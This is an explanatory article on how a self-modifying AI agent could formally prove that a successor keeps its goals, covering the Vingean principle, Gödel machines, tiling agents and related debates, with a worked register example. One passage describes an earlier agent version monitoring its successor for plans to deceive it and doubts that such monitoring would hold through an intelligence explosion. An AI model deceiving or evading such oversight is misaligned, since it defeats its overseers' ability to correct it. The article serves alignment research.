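# Formal proof about a successor's source code, and the limits of logic in the physical world

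## What does it mean for an agent to reason about its successor?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a robot's controller. Some agents can modify themselves. For example, a program with write access to its own source code can replace its planning routine with a faster one, which can replace itself in turn. Before each replacement, the program has to judge whether the new code will still serve the same goal. One proposal is to require a mathematical proof. Source code is an exact text that a computer executes by exact rules, so the agent could treat "this code will behave as I require" as a theorem and make the change only when it has a proof. Computer scientists and logicians have worked on versions of this proposal since the early 2000s, and many of their findings concern its difficulties.

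Most of this work describes self-modification as if it involved two agents. Suppose a program rewrites itself at noon. The code running at 11.59 selects the new code, and after noon the old code has no control. It might as well have built a second machine and switched itself off. "Successor" therefore means either a separate agent that an agent builds or the later version of an agent that modifies itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. It argues that such an agent's future self is one more part of its environment, with no privileged status, and that building a successor that shares your goals does not differ deeply from keeping your own goals the same over time. In *Vingean reflection*, a 2016 wiki article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the point to ordinary thinking. A chess player able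 to model itself would not spend another minute on a move if it expected that minute's thoughts to aim at losing.

The equivalence has a limit, because a program that rewrites itself can copy its stated goal exactly, while a person who builds a machine must first get the goal into it, and people cannot write out in full what they want. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a further problem, which delegating to another agent raises more directly than delegating to one's future self. Both cases still raise the question of trust between agents with unequal power. At the start, the first agent holds all the power because it decides exactly what to build. Afterwards, the successor holds it because it is more capable.

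### The Vingean principle

A successor is worth building only if it can do something its builder cannot, and a builder who could predict its every choice could make those choices unaided. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make this argument in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that if the parent could check what its successor would do in all scenarios, the successor would not be smarter in any way. The Vingean principle follows from this argument and holds that an agent must be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. Trusting a successor here means being willing to run it without approving each of its moves.

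The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who ran into the difficulty while writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story.

People may be able to build something smarter than themselves responsibly even if they cannot predict its individual actions. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves. If they could have, they could have played those moves against Kasparov themselves. But they knew that it searched through possible continuations of the game and ranked the resulting positions by how favourable they were to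 its own side. From that design they could predict that it would steer the game towards a win, and they were more confident of that result than of any particular move.

Arbital uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to show that what you believe about Deep Blue includes more than a list of move probabilities. At every turn, you write down how probable you think each possible move by Deep Blue is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your list. You then have the same forecast of the next move for both players, but different forecasts of the game. When Deep Blue makes a move that you thought improbable, you conclude that its search rated that move above all the others, including the one you thought best, and you expect to lose sooner. When RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it picked a bad move by chance, and you expect to win sooner. The difference comes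 from your belief about how Deep Blue selects its moves, and a builder needs this kind of belief about a successor.

The principle fails in a domain so simple and closed that the builder already knows perfect play, such as noughts and crosses. It also depends on limited time and computing power. As a reader points out in a comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's computation by hand and so predict its exact moves. The principle therefore sets no absolute bound on what one mind can know of another. This does little to help a builder, because running the successor's whole computation for every situation it might meet would mean doing the successor's work in advance. The builder also lacks the successor's future observations, and would lack them even if the two were equally clever.

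Reasoning about a successor under this constraint is called Vingean reflection. People do it all the time in a small way. Demski and Garrabrant mention the traveller who plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a later self. The traveller has a reasonable expectation of success, as the Deep Blue programmers had, and the question is whether an agent could have more certainty than that.

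One answer is the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will be beneficial. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft on "tiling agents", which approve successors of the same design as themselves, which in turn approve successors of that design, and so on. They named the Vingean principle in the draft and described a logical obstacle to such chains. In January 2015 Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on this problem in *Vingean Reflection*. In their abstract, which appears in full in MIRI's *New report*, they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend studying proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding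 Trust*, sketched tiling results for agents that weigh probabilities instead.

### Formal systems and proofs

"Proof" has a narrow meaning in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms together with rules of inference that generate new statements from them. A proof is a list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. A computer can check a proof mechanically by comparing each line with the axioms and rules. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing this with finding a proof, because systems strong enough to do arithmetic have a mechanical test for whether a list of statements is a proof, but usually none for whether a given statement has one.

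The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a symbol for zero and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that 2 is SS0 and 3 is SSS0. Two of its axioms govern addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

Here is a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. The second axiom gives SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0), and the first gives SS0 + 0 = SS0. Substituting the second result into the first gives SS0 + S0 = SSS0. A proof that 2 + 6 = 8 works the same way, with six uses of the second axiom and one of the first. Peano arithmetic also has a principle of induction, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. Induction matters here because it lets us prove theorems about infinitely many cases without checking each one.

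Arithmetic can express statements about source code through a method of coding that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. He assigned a number to each symbol and used these to give each formula a single number. In a worked example from *Godels Incompleteness Theorems Worksheet*, a formula of ten symbols becomes a 98-digit number, the product of the first ten primes, each raised to the power of the number for one symbol. Lists of formulas, programs and program states also have code numbers, so statements about programs become statements about numbers. For any given program, Soares and Fallenstein can write a sentence of Peano arithmetic that is true exactly when the program produces a certain output.

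Proofs are lists of formulas, so the system can also express facts about its own proofs. For any statement φ, there is an arithmetical sentence meaning "some number is the code of a proof of φ". Logicians abbreviate it as □φ, "there is a proof of φ". It is easy to confuse φ with □φ. If φ is "2 + 6 = 8", then φ is about 2, 6 and 8, whereas □φ is about the existence of a certain list of formulas. A formal system is sound when everything it proves is true, and consistent when it never proves both a statement and its denial. A sound system must be consistent, since a statement and its denial can't both be true.

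Suppose an agent reads its successor's code and finds that it permits an action only when the successor has a proof that the action is safe. The agent then knows directly that there will be a proof of safety (□φ), but it wants to know that the action is safe (φ). To infer φ from □φ, the agent must assume that the successor's formal system is sound, and Löb's theorem (1955) severely restricts when an agent can make that assumption about its own system.

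Classical logic has one more feature that makes proof attractive, which is monotonicity: a conclusion once proved survives any further consistent premise. Say that an agent has proved that a certain program outputs the number 6. It then learns that the program is four thousand lines long and that a competitor wrote it. The proof stands as it stood before. Degrees of belief are not like this. An agent may be 99% sure of the program because of its good test record, and much less sure on hearing that the seller paid the tester. (The premise has to be consistent with the others because a contradiction entails every statement in classical logic, and so entails the denial of the theorem along with the theorem.)

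### Expected utility and a task with two registers

The main alternative to acting on proof is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. A small task shows how this works and where it conflicts with the Vingean principle.

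A computer has two registers, storage cells that each hold a whole number, and both start at 0. The goal is for them to end up holding two numbers that add to 8 and multiply to 12. The only such numbers are 2 and 6, because both must solve t² − 8t + 12 = (t − 2)(t − 6) = 0.

| Final state of the registers | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 | $20 |
| Untouched, both still 0 | $0 |
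| Anything else | −$1,000 |

The middle row is the null outcome, the harmless default if a successor never acts. An agent may fill the registers itself or build a successor to do it.

Suppose an agent counts each dollar as one unit of utility and believes with probability p that its successor will write a correct pair, and otherwise a wrong one. The expected utility of running the successor is 20p − 1,000(1 − p). At p = 0.99 this is a gain of $9.80, which is better than leaving the registers alone, but at p = 0.98 it is a loss of 40 cents. The break-even point is 1,000/1,020, a little over 98%, so the agent should run the successor only if it is very nearly certain that the pair will be correct. The payoffs represent a self-modification that brings a modest gain if it goes well and a disaster if it does not.

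If the agent has the successor's source code, it is unclear where p would come from. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, an assumption called logical omniscience. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A probabilistic reasoner may be unsure which chute the ball will come out of because it is unsure which machine is in the box. Once it knows the machine, the theory assumes it also knows the chute, however long the calculation. A real reasoner could study the full blueprint and still have no idea. The same applies to source code. An ideal maximiser of expected utility that knew its successor's code, and the inputs the code would receive, would already know every action the successor would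 take. The Vingean principle rules this out, which is why Fallenstein and Soares turned to agents that use proofs.

A proof can leave the successor's actions open. The register task is of course tiny, and anyone can solve it in their head, so it illustrates the principle only if the builder does without the answer. The builder must then avoid proving "the successor will write 2 and 6". It can instead aim at this:

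*For all numbers x and y, if the successor writes x and y, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.*

In Yudkowsky's formal version of the Vingean principle, an agent should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for all". A builder could prove the "for all" sentence from the way the code tests each pair before writing it, without learning which pair passes. The sentence is also true of a successor that writes nothing and earns $0.

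## Why would an agent prove things about code instead of modelling the world?

People who want to know whether a machine is safe usually model it, test it and estimate how often it will fail, and almost never prove a theorem about it. An agent could judge its successor in the same way, so the proposal to use proof needs a defence. Its supporters have given three independent arguments: a proof can cover actions the agent cannot foresee, code is exact enough to prove things about, and ordinary error rates become intolerable over a long series of changes.

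### Covering every action at once

A flawed successor in the register task shows what a "for all" proof adds to testing. Suppose the successor tries pairs of numbers from 0 to 255 and checks them in eight-bit arithmetic, which rolls over to 0 after 255. It writes the first pair whose sum comes out as 8 and whose product comes out as 12. The pair 130 and 134 passes this check, although the sum is really 264 (256 + 8) and the product is 17,420 (68 × 256 + 12). If the successor reaches this pair before it reaches 2 and 6, the builder loses $1,000.

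Of the 65,536 possible pairs, eight pass the check, and six of those are wrong. A builder who tried out the check on 1,000 random pairs would have only about a 9% chance of coming across one of the six. A builder who tried to prove the "for all" sentence would get stuck at the step from "the sum comes out as 8" to "the sum is 8", and would find the flaw there. (Here a computer could simply try all the pairs. With 64-bit numbers there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ of them, while the proof for a corrected check would be no longer than before.)

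Proof therefore beats sampling here, but that doesn't show it is better than using probabilities. An agent can assign a probability to a "for all" sentence just as it can to a single move. Suppose the agent is sure that the successor will write something, and 99.5% sure that whatever pair it writes will be correct. Running the successor is then worth 20 × 0.995 − 1,000 × 0.005 = $14.90, which the agent can calculate without predicting which pair the successor will write.

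The standard theory assumes logical omniscience, so it offers no way to arrive at 99.5%. Soares and Fallenstein explain that coherent probabilities for mathematical sentences are usually defined by a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence. If a proof of the "for all" sentence exists, the sentence holds in every theory with the same axioms, so its probability must be 1, even if nobody has found the proof. If the code writes a wrong pair, the probability must be 0. By this standard, an agent that has read the code and is 99.5% sure is incoherent. Backwards induction in game theory has the same problem, because it evaluates a smarter agent by working out what that agent would do. The post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* therefore describes Vingean uncertainty as a large departure from standard utility theory and game theory.

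This argument exposes a gap in the theory of expected utility, but it doesn't show that proof is the right way to fill it. A theory of how an agent can reasonably be 99.5% sure of a mathematical claim would fill it too. Soares and Fallenstein concede in a footnote that an agent which reasoned perfectly under this kind of uncertainty would also reason well about constructing successors. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory theory of that kind. The argument is weaker today than when MIRI's researchers first made it, because logical induction, which dates from 2016, goes some way towards such a theory, and Demski and colleagues now study trust between agents that maximize expected utility.

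### Exact states on a chip

The voltages in a computer's circuits vary continuously, but engineers design the circuits to treat any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1, and to push each signal back into its range as it passes. Small disturbances therefore die out instead of building up, and each state of the machine follows from the previous one by an exact rule. A logician can take that rule as an axiom. There is no such rule for a chair, whose behaviour depends on the grain of the wood, the glue and the person sitting on it.

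Yudkowsky argues that an agent makes its first self-modifications inside a chip, so exact methods might work there even if they are hopeless for most other purposes. The 2013 draft on tiling agents acknowledges that first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is", fits little of the real world outside such chips. Fallenstein drew the same boundary in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. Fallenstein expected a future AI to prove theorems about all of its own component parts, but not to use logic to reason about objects such as chairs. The theorems would describe the program as it runs on an ideal computer, and the AI would use probabilities to allow for real hardware, where a cosmic ray can hit a transistor.

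We often want a successor to achieve something outside its computer. The register task is an exception, because its goal is a fact about the computer's memory, so a proof can show that the goal will be achieved. But if the successor runs a hospital's heating, no theorem about its code alone can establish that the wards will be warm, because that also depends on the pipes and the weather. Fallenstein gives modest examples of what an AI might prove about an image-processing algorithm, such as that it always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it performs correctly under assumptions that experience has shown to hold in a very large number of cases.

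Proof may be impractical even for what happens inside the chip. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification, the machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, scales badly because the computations become intractable and people have to spend many hours writing the specification. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would be smarter than people and wouldn't tire of long chains of dull lemmas, and that their designers might give them intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. This reply predicts the abilities of machines that nobody had built. It also addresses the labour of proving better than the problem of writing specifications, since a machine that proves things quickly still needs a specification.

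A more basic objection is that Rice's theorem (1953), a result in the theory of computation, seems to rule out an agent that checks its successors by reading their code. Under the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property, such as "never outputs a wrong pair", and others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The objection came up in the comments on Muehlhauser's 2013 LessWrong post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, and both sides rejected it. Fallenstein sketched why the theorem is true, using an agent that wants to know whether a new routine for choosing actions will do better than its present one. Suppose a checker could always tell. Then someone could write a new routine that applies the checker to its own code. If the checker returns "better", the routine does exactly what the old one would have done, and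 so is no better. If the checker returns "not better", the routine follows a third routine that is better than the old one. Either way the checker is wrong. But this shows only that every checker fails on some programs, and a checker can still work on a large and useful class of them.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford who had published on the verification of systems with random behaviour, made the same point from practice. Program analysts routinely prove facts about programs, and an agent that picks its own successor can pick one that is easy to analyse. In one method he described, the analyst divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The diagram then allows everything the program can do, and perhaps some things it can't. If no path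 in the diagram leads to a bad group, the program cannot reach one, and a computer can check this because the diagram is finite.

For the register task, three groups are enough: both registers at 0, a correct pair, and anything else. If the successor first makes an exact check and then fills both registers in one step, there is an arrow from the first group to the second and none to the third. With this method, the agent must reject some successors that are safe but too hard to analyze. Steinhardt didn't find this very restrictive. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work already started from agents that accept only changes that come with a proof, and that its difficulties had nothing to do with Rice's theorem.

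### Errors over a billion changes

An error rate that hardly matters for one change can be a serious risk over many. Suppose each change to an agent's code has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal. The chance that the goal survives a million changes is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. More generally, if each of n changes has an independent chance p of error, the chance of no error is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

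| Number of changes | Chance of error per change | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

In the interview, Fallenstein assumed that an AI would rewrite itself billions of times and took 99% as the target, which gives the failure rate of 1 in 100 billion in the bottom row. Nobody could establish such a rate by trial and error, because being 95% confident that failures are rarer than that would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions the AI will actually face. As Fallenstein told MIRI, an agent has to judge an early rewrite by how things turn out once the AI is superintelligent and operates across the solar system, and it can't simulate that without already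 having such resources. Fallenstein concluded that formally verified proof is the only known way to reach the necessary confidence.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If they are, a million changes with a one-in-a-million chance of error each have a 63% chance of producing at least one error. But the errors might all come from a single flaw in the agent's method, which has a one-in-a-million chance of existing and would spoil every change. Each change would then be exactly as risky as before, but the chance of any error would be one in a million.

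Yudkowsky argues for proof as a way to avoid a fresh, independent chance of corruption each time an agent modifies itself. Over a billion changes, even a small chance each time makes corruption nearly certain. If the agent checks every change against the same specification, with the same axioms and the same proof checker, then all the changes share the risk that one of these is wrong, and the agent takes that risk once instead of a billion times. He doesn't claim that proof makes self-modification perfectly safe.

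But a shared mistake also causes harm at every step. If the builder in the register task miscopies the specification and asks for a product of 15 instead of 12, the numbers 3 and 5 satisfy it. A million successors could each come with a valid proof, and each would still write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a specification is wrong in this way. With the error rate in the bottom row of the table, the chance of success over a billion changes is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Perfect proofs would raise it only to 95%, so this agent would gain more from checking the specification again than from improving the proofs.

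Steinhardt argued that statistics offers other ways to stop errors from piling up. He suggested a martingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. For example, an agent could have a risk score between 0 and 1, where 1 means its goal is lost for good. The score starts at 1/128, and each change the agent makes either doubles it or sends it to 0, with equal probability. The score can reach 1 only by doubling seven times in a row, which has a probability of 1/128. The agent's risk of ever losing its goal is therefore under 1%, however many changes it makes.

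Fallenstein's answer was that martingales allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that an agent still needs extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites. The arithmetic is right. The chances of first failing at the first change, the second change and so on add up to the total chance of failure, so if that total is below 1% over a billion changes, the average must be below 1 in 100 billion. This holds for any method, including proof. It determines how small the risk must be, but gives the agent no grounds for believing that the risk is that small. Anyone who uses a martingale has to know that the score never rises on average, which is hard to know about situations no agent has yet been in.

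Proof has a similar difficulty. The argument about errors requires near-certainty that a rewrite will turn out well in the world, perhaps far in the future, but the argument about chips supports near-certainty only about what a program does on an ideal computer. An agent can have the second without the first, and the gap is largest in exactly the cases that Fallenstein worried about.

### Whether ordinary reasoning is enough

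In the LessWrong thread, Steinhardt mainly questioned whether proof was needed at all. People predict their own future behaviour fairly well without proving anything, and he had seen no argument that AI systems must be different. Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment. Suppose someone makes a working copy of Steinhardt's brain in software, and the copy starts to modify itself, aiming to become superintelligent while keeping its values. It plans billions of mostly small changes and judges each one by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the copy would either end up broken or with very different values, or work out how much confidence it needed in each change, realise it couldn't reach that level, and stop. Fallenstein offered to reconsider if Steinhardt could make a convincing case that the copy would succeed.

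Neither of them had evidence to settle this, since no person has ever made a billion changes to their own mind. The thought experiment does show that people's ability to predict themselves through slow, shallow changes is weak evidence that the same reasoning would work for a billion deep ones.

Steinhardt then repeated his objection that the argument for studying the logical obstacles was very abstract, that MIRI had given no concrete example of a system that ran into them, and that everything he knew from AI and verification pointed the other way. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, and explained that nobody could write down a self-rewriting general AI that met the obstacle because nobody could write down a general AI at all. But Fallenstein did identify a difference between the verification tools of the time and what a self-modifying agent needs. Those tools could prove, for example,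 that a loop ends because a counter goes down by one each time until it reaches zero. An agent at the start of a long chain can't check its millionth successor this way, because that successor will use design principles the agent doesn't understand. The agent needs a general reason to think that each successor will reason correctly about the next. Soares and Fallenstein later gave a military example, in which existing methods could check that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general in charge of a whole war would be a different problem altogether.

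Another commenter in the thread supported Steinhardt with the example of an agent that proposes to replace a slow sorting routine in its code with a faster one. Any sensible safety check should be able to approve that change. The agent only needs to prove that the two routines return the same result for every list, which it can do without reasoning about the successor's judgement. Many improvements may be like this. The dispute is about changes to the part of the agent that evaluates further changes.

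The two did not reach agreement. Steinhardt thought there was likely some form of reasoning that is closer to human thought than to logic, escapes Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely. Paul Christiano, whose work on probability and logic had come up in the thread, defended the research on narrower grounds. He argued that even if people can reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, nobody had a formal framework for such reasoning, and that it was worth understanding.

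Christiano later questioned whether a long unsupervised chain is necessary. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to one of his posts, describes an agent that makes only ten or twenty significant improvements to itself. If each makes it about 30% more efficient, ten make it more than 13 times as efficient and twenty make it 190 times as efficient. The old version keeps running after it builds a new one, and watches the new version's reasoning for mistakes and for plans to deceive it. If it finds any, it can shut the new version down and correct the fault. The improved agent must then invent a method reliable enough for the far longer series of changes to come.

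This proposal greatly weakens the argument from errors. To have a 99% chance of getting through twenty independent changes safely, the agent can tolerate an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 per change, instead of 1 in 100 billion. With monitoring, it can tolerate a higher rate still, because an error that the old version catches and repairs does no lasting harm.

The reply grants that the plan has a good chance of working if the first agent shares its makers' values, reasons about computers and the world as well as they do, and has a design clean enough for the monitors to read. But it leaves in doubt whether anyone could build such an agent in time and know that they had. An agent might pass every test its makers can devise and then reason badly about a kind of problem they never gave it, and they can't run the whole process a hundred times to see how often it goes well. The essay also doubts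 that monitoring would be reliable enough throughout an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which each AI designs a more capable one.

### Proof as a model

None of this work assumes that a real AI would act on proofs alone. Fallenstein had called the proof-based agent a toy model two years before making the concession in MIRI's *Vingean Reflection* abstract, and had agreed that any practical AI would be uncertain about many things and need probabilities. The researchers kept to proof partly because people already use formal logic when they want extreme reliability, as they often do for autopilot software. A self-modifying agent might likewise use something close to formal verification for its most dangerous decisions and looser reasoning for everything else.

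They also hoped that difficulties found in logic would be general. The program that defeated the checker in Rice's theorem ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of the checker's prediction. Löb's theorem rests on a similar self-referential argument, and Fallenstein pointed out that such arguments also work against simple ways of reasoning with probabilities. If so, switching from proofs to probabilities would not automatically remove the problem, and logic is the easier place to study it because its rules are exact.

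It is uncertain how far the likeness goes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, published a document in which a reviewer took MIRI to believe that obstacles to proof will also be obstacles for practical reasoners. The response in that document was that this did not quite capture MIRI's view. In the interview, Fallenstein made the weaker claim that the work had a decent chance of leading to insights that would lead to further insights.

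*Trustworthy automated philosophy?* gives an example of how a practical agent might use both kinds of reasoning. Suppose an AI needs a database program that must not fail. It would use ordinary, uncertain judgement to choose the algorithms, since a poor choice would only make the program slower. It would then use something very like a formal proof to make sure that the finished code meets its specification.

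## How would an agent prove that a successor is safe to build?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. It divides its time between a problem solver, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, that deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher that looks for new code along with the required proof. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite even the proof searcher.

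### The Gödel machine

The searcher starts from axioms that the designers put into the initial program. The hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the memory. For example, the instruction pointer, a number that gives the location of the next instruction, goes up by one at every step unless the program jumps elsewhere. Other axioms give the text of the initial program, so that the machine can prove statements about itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. The environment axioms state what the designers assume about the outside world. They might assume that it is completely predictable, or only that it follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set.

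The designers also supply the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability theory, axioms that assign rewards and penalties to events, and a definition of utility. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. For the register task, the reward axioms would encode the payoff table. There could be almost no environment axioms, because the goal concerns only the computer's memory.

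The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or adding a line that records what part of the memory currently holds. The last option lets the machine use its observations, and it saves work when running a program is the fastest way to find out its output. None of these moves can put an incorrect line into a proof, so it does no harm if most proof techniques are nonsense.

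Each technique gets running time in proportion to a probability that the designers fix in advance, and shorter techniques get higher probabilities. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of the steps a given technique would need to find a proof. The constant is roughly one divided by the technique's probability, so it can be enormous. Suppose a technique is twenty instructions long, and each instruction is one of ten equally likely options. Its probability is 1 in 10²⁰, so the searcher might take about three trillion years to find a proof that the technique could find in one second.

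Schmidhuber hopes that a Gödel machine would find a way to speed up its own searcher early on. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes Gödel machines among the brute-force methods, which are optimal in theory but not feasible in practice. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks, without the requirement of proof.

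The machine switches to new code only when it has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

*The utility of switching to the new code at time t is greater than the utility of not switching at time t.*

The time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time, and the machine waits until t to switch. It doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, it only has to prove that the change will save more time over the machine's life than it takes to make.

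### What the optimality claim assumes

Schmidhuber proves that every such change is "globally optimal", even though the target theorem compares the new code only with leaving the old code in place. This comparison is enough because the search continues if the machine keeps the old code, so the value of not switching includes the value of anything better that the searcher would find later.

Suppose, for example, that the register task charges one cent for each step of computation. The machine's present solver would need another 900 steps to fill the registers correctly, for a net payoff of $11. The searcher finds a rewrite that would finish in 100 steps, for $19. An even better rewrite would finish in 10 steps, but the searcher would take 300 more steps to find it, so waiting is worth only $16.90. The target theorem is true, and the machine should switch. If the searcher could find the better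 rewrite in 50 steps, waiting would be worth $19.40, and the machine should wait. "Globally optimal" therefore means that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher's later finds, even though a better program may exist.

Schmidhuber assumes that the designers can write the utility function in formal terms and that the axioms are consistent. The optimality claim also needs the axioms to be true of the actual machine and its surroundings, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. Suppose the designers mistakenly write an axiom in which the instruction for writing to a register stores one more than the number it receives, while the real hardware stores the number itself. The mistake contradicts none of the other axioms. The machine can then prove that sending 1 and 5 to the registers will earn $20, but sending them actually loses $1,000.

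This is harder to ensure for the environment than for the hardware. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that logical certainty is an illusion when an agent's goal concerns the environment, because the proofs then depend on arbitrary assumptions about prior probabilities. Schmidhuber answers doubts about proof in an uncertain world by saying that designers can add the standard axioms of probability. These axioms let the machine express its uncertainty in a proof, but they don't justify the prior probabilities.

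The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove is one. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because he thinks people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt a change to a program because it did well in tests, without having or expecting a proof, and many of those changes are real improvements.

Schmidhuber correctly points out that a proof of a target theorem covers the machine's whole future, including every later rewrite the new code will make, so such a theorem is hard to prove. If the new code will also rewrite itself based on proofs, the old code has to show that those rewrites will turn out well, before anyone has found the proofs behind them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff isolated this step in their draft on tiling agents.

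### From parent to successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are simpler than a Gödel machine. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out, a Gödel machine still maximizes utility, but it requires a proof where other agents use a calculation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents have a goal G instead of something to maximize. G is a statement that is either true or false of the outcome. The agents also have a criterion of action, which is what an agent must prove before it acts. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action achieves G.

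For the register task, G is the statement that the registers end up holding two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. The parent is considering whether to build a successor that runs this program:

1. A part called the suggester proposes two numbers, x and y, along with a text that it offers as a proof.
2. A part called the verifier checks whether the text is a valid proof that writing x and y achieves G.
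3. If the proof is valid, the program writes both numbers into the registers in a single step and halts.
4. If the proof is invalid, the program returns to the suggester.

The parent wants to know what will happen if it runs this program. In the table, a stands for any action the successor could take, N for the null outcome, and □ for "the successor's formal system has a proof that".

| Step | General form | In the register task |
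|---|---|---|
| Code premise | For every a, if the successor takes a, then □(a achieves G) | If the program writes x and y, there is a proof that writing them gives a sum of 8 and a product of 12 |
| Soundness premise | For every a, if □(a achieves G), then a achieves G | If there is such a proof, writing x and y really does give that sum and product |
| Success of actions | For every a, if the successor takes a, then G | Any pair the program writes is correct |
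| Inaction premise | If the successor takes no action, then N | If the program never writes a pair, both registers stay at 0 |
| Conclusion | If the parent builds the successor, then G or N | The program earns $20 or $0, and never loses $1,000 |

The parent gets the code premise by reading the program. Only one instruction writes to the registers, and the program reaches it only after the verifier has accepted a proof. The verifier accepts only valid proofs. The parent can prove all of this without knowing which numbers the suggester will propose, as the Vingean principle requires.

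The code premise and the soundness premise together imply that the successor's actions succeed. Suppose the successor writes x and y. By the code premise, there is a proof that writing x and y achieves G. By the soundness premise, what the successor's system has proved is true, so writing x and y does achieve G. The successor has written them, so G holds. This reasoning works for any x and y, so the parent can conclude that G holds for every pair the successor writes.

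The inaction premise also comes from the code, but only if the suggester does its rough work in some other part of the memory. Otherwise, the registers could change before the verifier has accepted anything. The program must also write both numbers at once. If it wrote 2 into one register and then crashed, the registers would hold 2 and 0, and the builder would lose $1,000.

Once the parent has proved that every action leads to G and that inaction leads to N, it can conclude that the outcome is G or N, because the successor either acts or doesn't.

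Suppose the successor's suggester first proposes 130 and 134, the pair that wrongly passed the eight-bit check. The proof text it supplies contains a line that turns 264 into 8. No axiom or rule of Peano arithmetic allows that line, so the verifier rejects the text. The suggester then proposes 3 and 5. It can prove that the sum is 8, but the product is 15, so the verifier rejects any purported proof that the product is 12.

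Finally the suggester proposes 2 and 6. Peano arithmetic has two axioms for multiplication:

- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

They give 2 × 6 = (2 × 5) + 2, then 2 × 5 = (2 × 4) + 2, and so on down to 2 × 0 = 0. Adding 2 six times gives 12. The text also contains the proof that 2 + 6 = 8 and a proof from the hardware axioms that the write instruction will store 2 and 6 and that nothing will change them after the program halts. The verifier accepts the text, and the program writes 2 and 6.

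The successor needs a proof of G before it acts, but the parent has proved only "G or N", so the parent could not build the successor if it used the successor's criterion. For long chains, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore need a version in which every agent acts on a proof of "G or N". The derivation still works with "G or N" in place of G, and the successor can use it to build a successor of its own.

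*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) deals with the null outcome differently. It either gives the first machine the information that the second will act in some way if activated, which removes the null outcome, or changes the goal so that searching exhaustively for a way to achieve it and finding none is also acceptable.

### The suggester and the verifier

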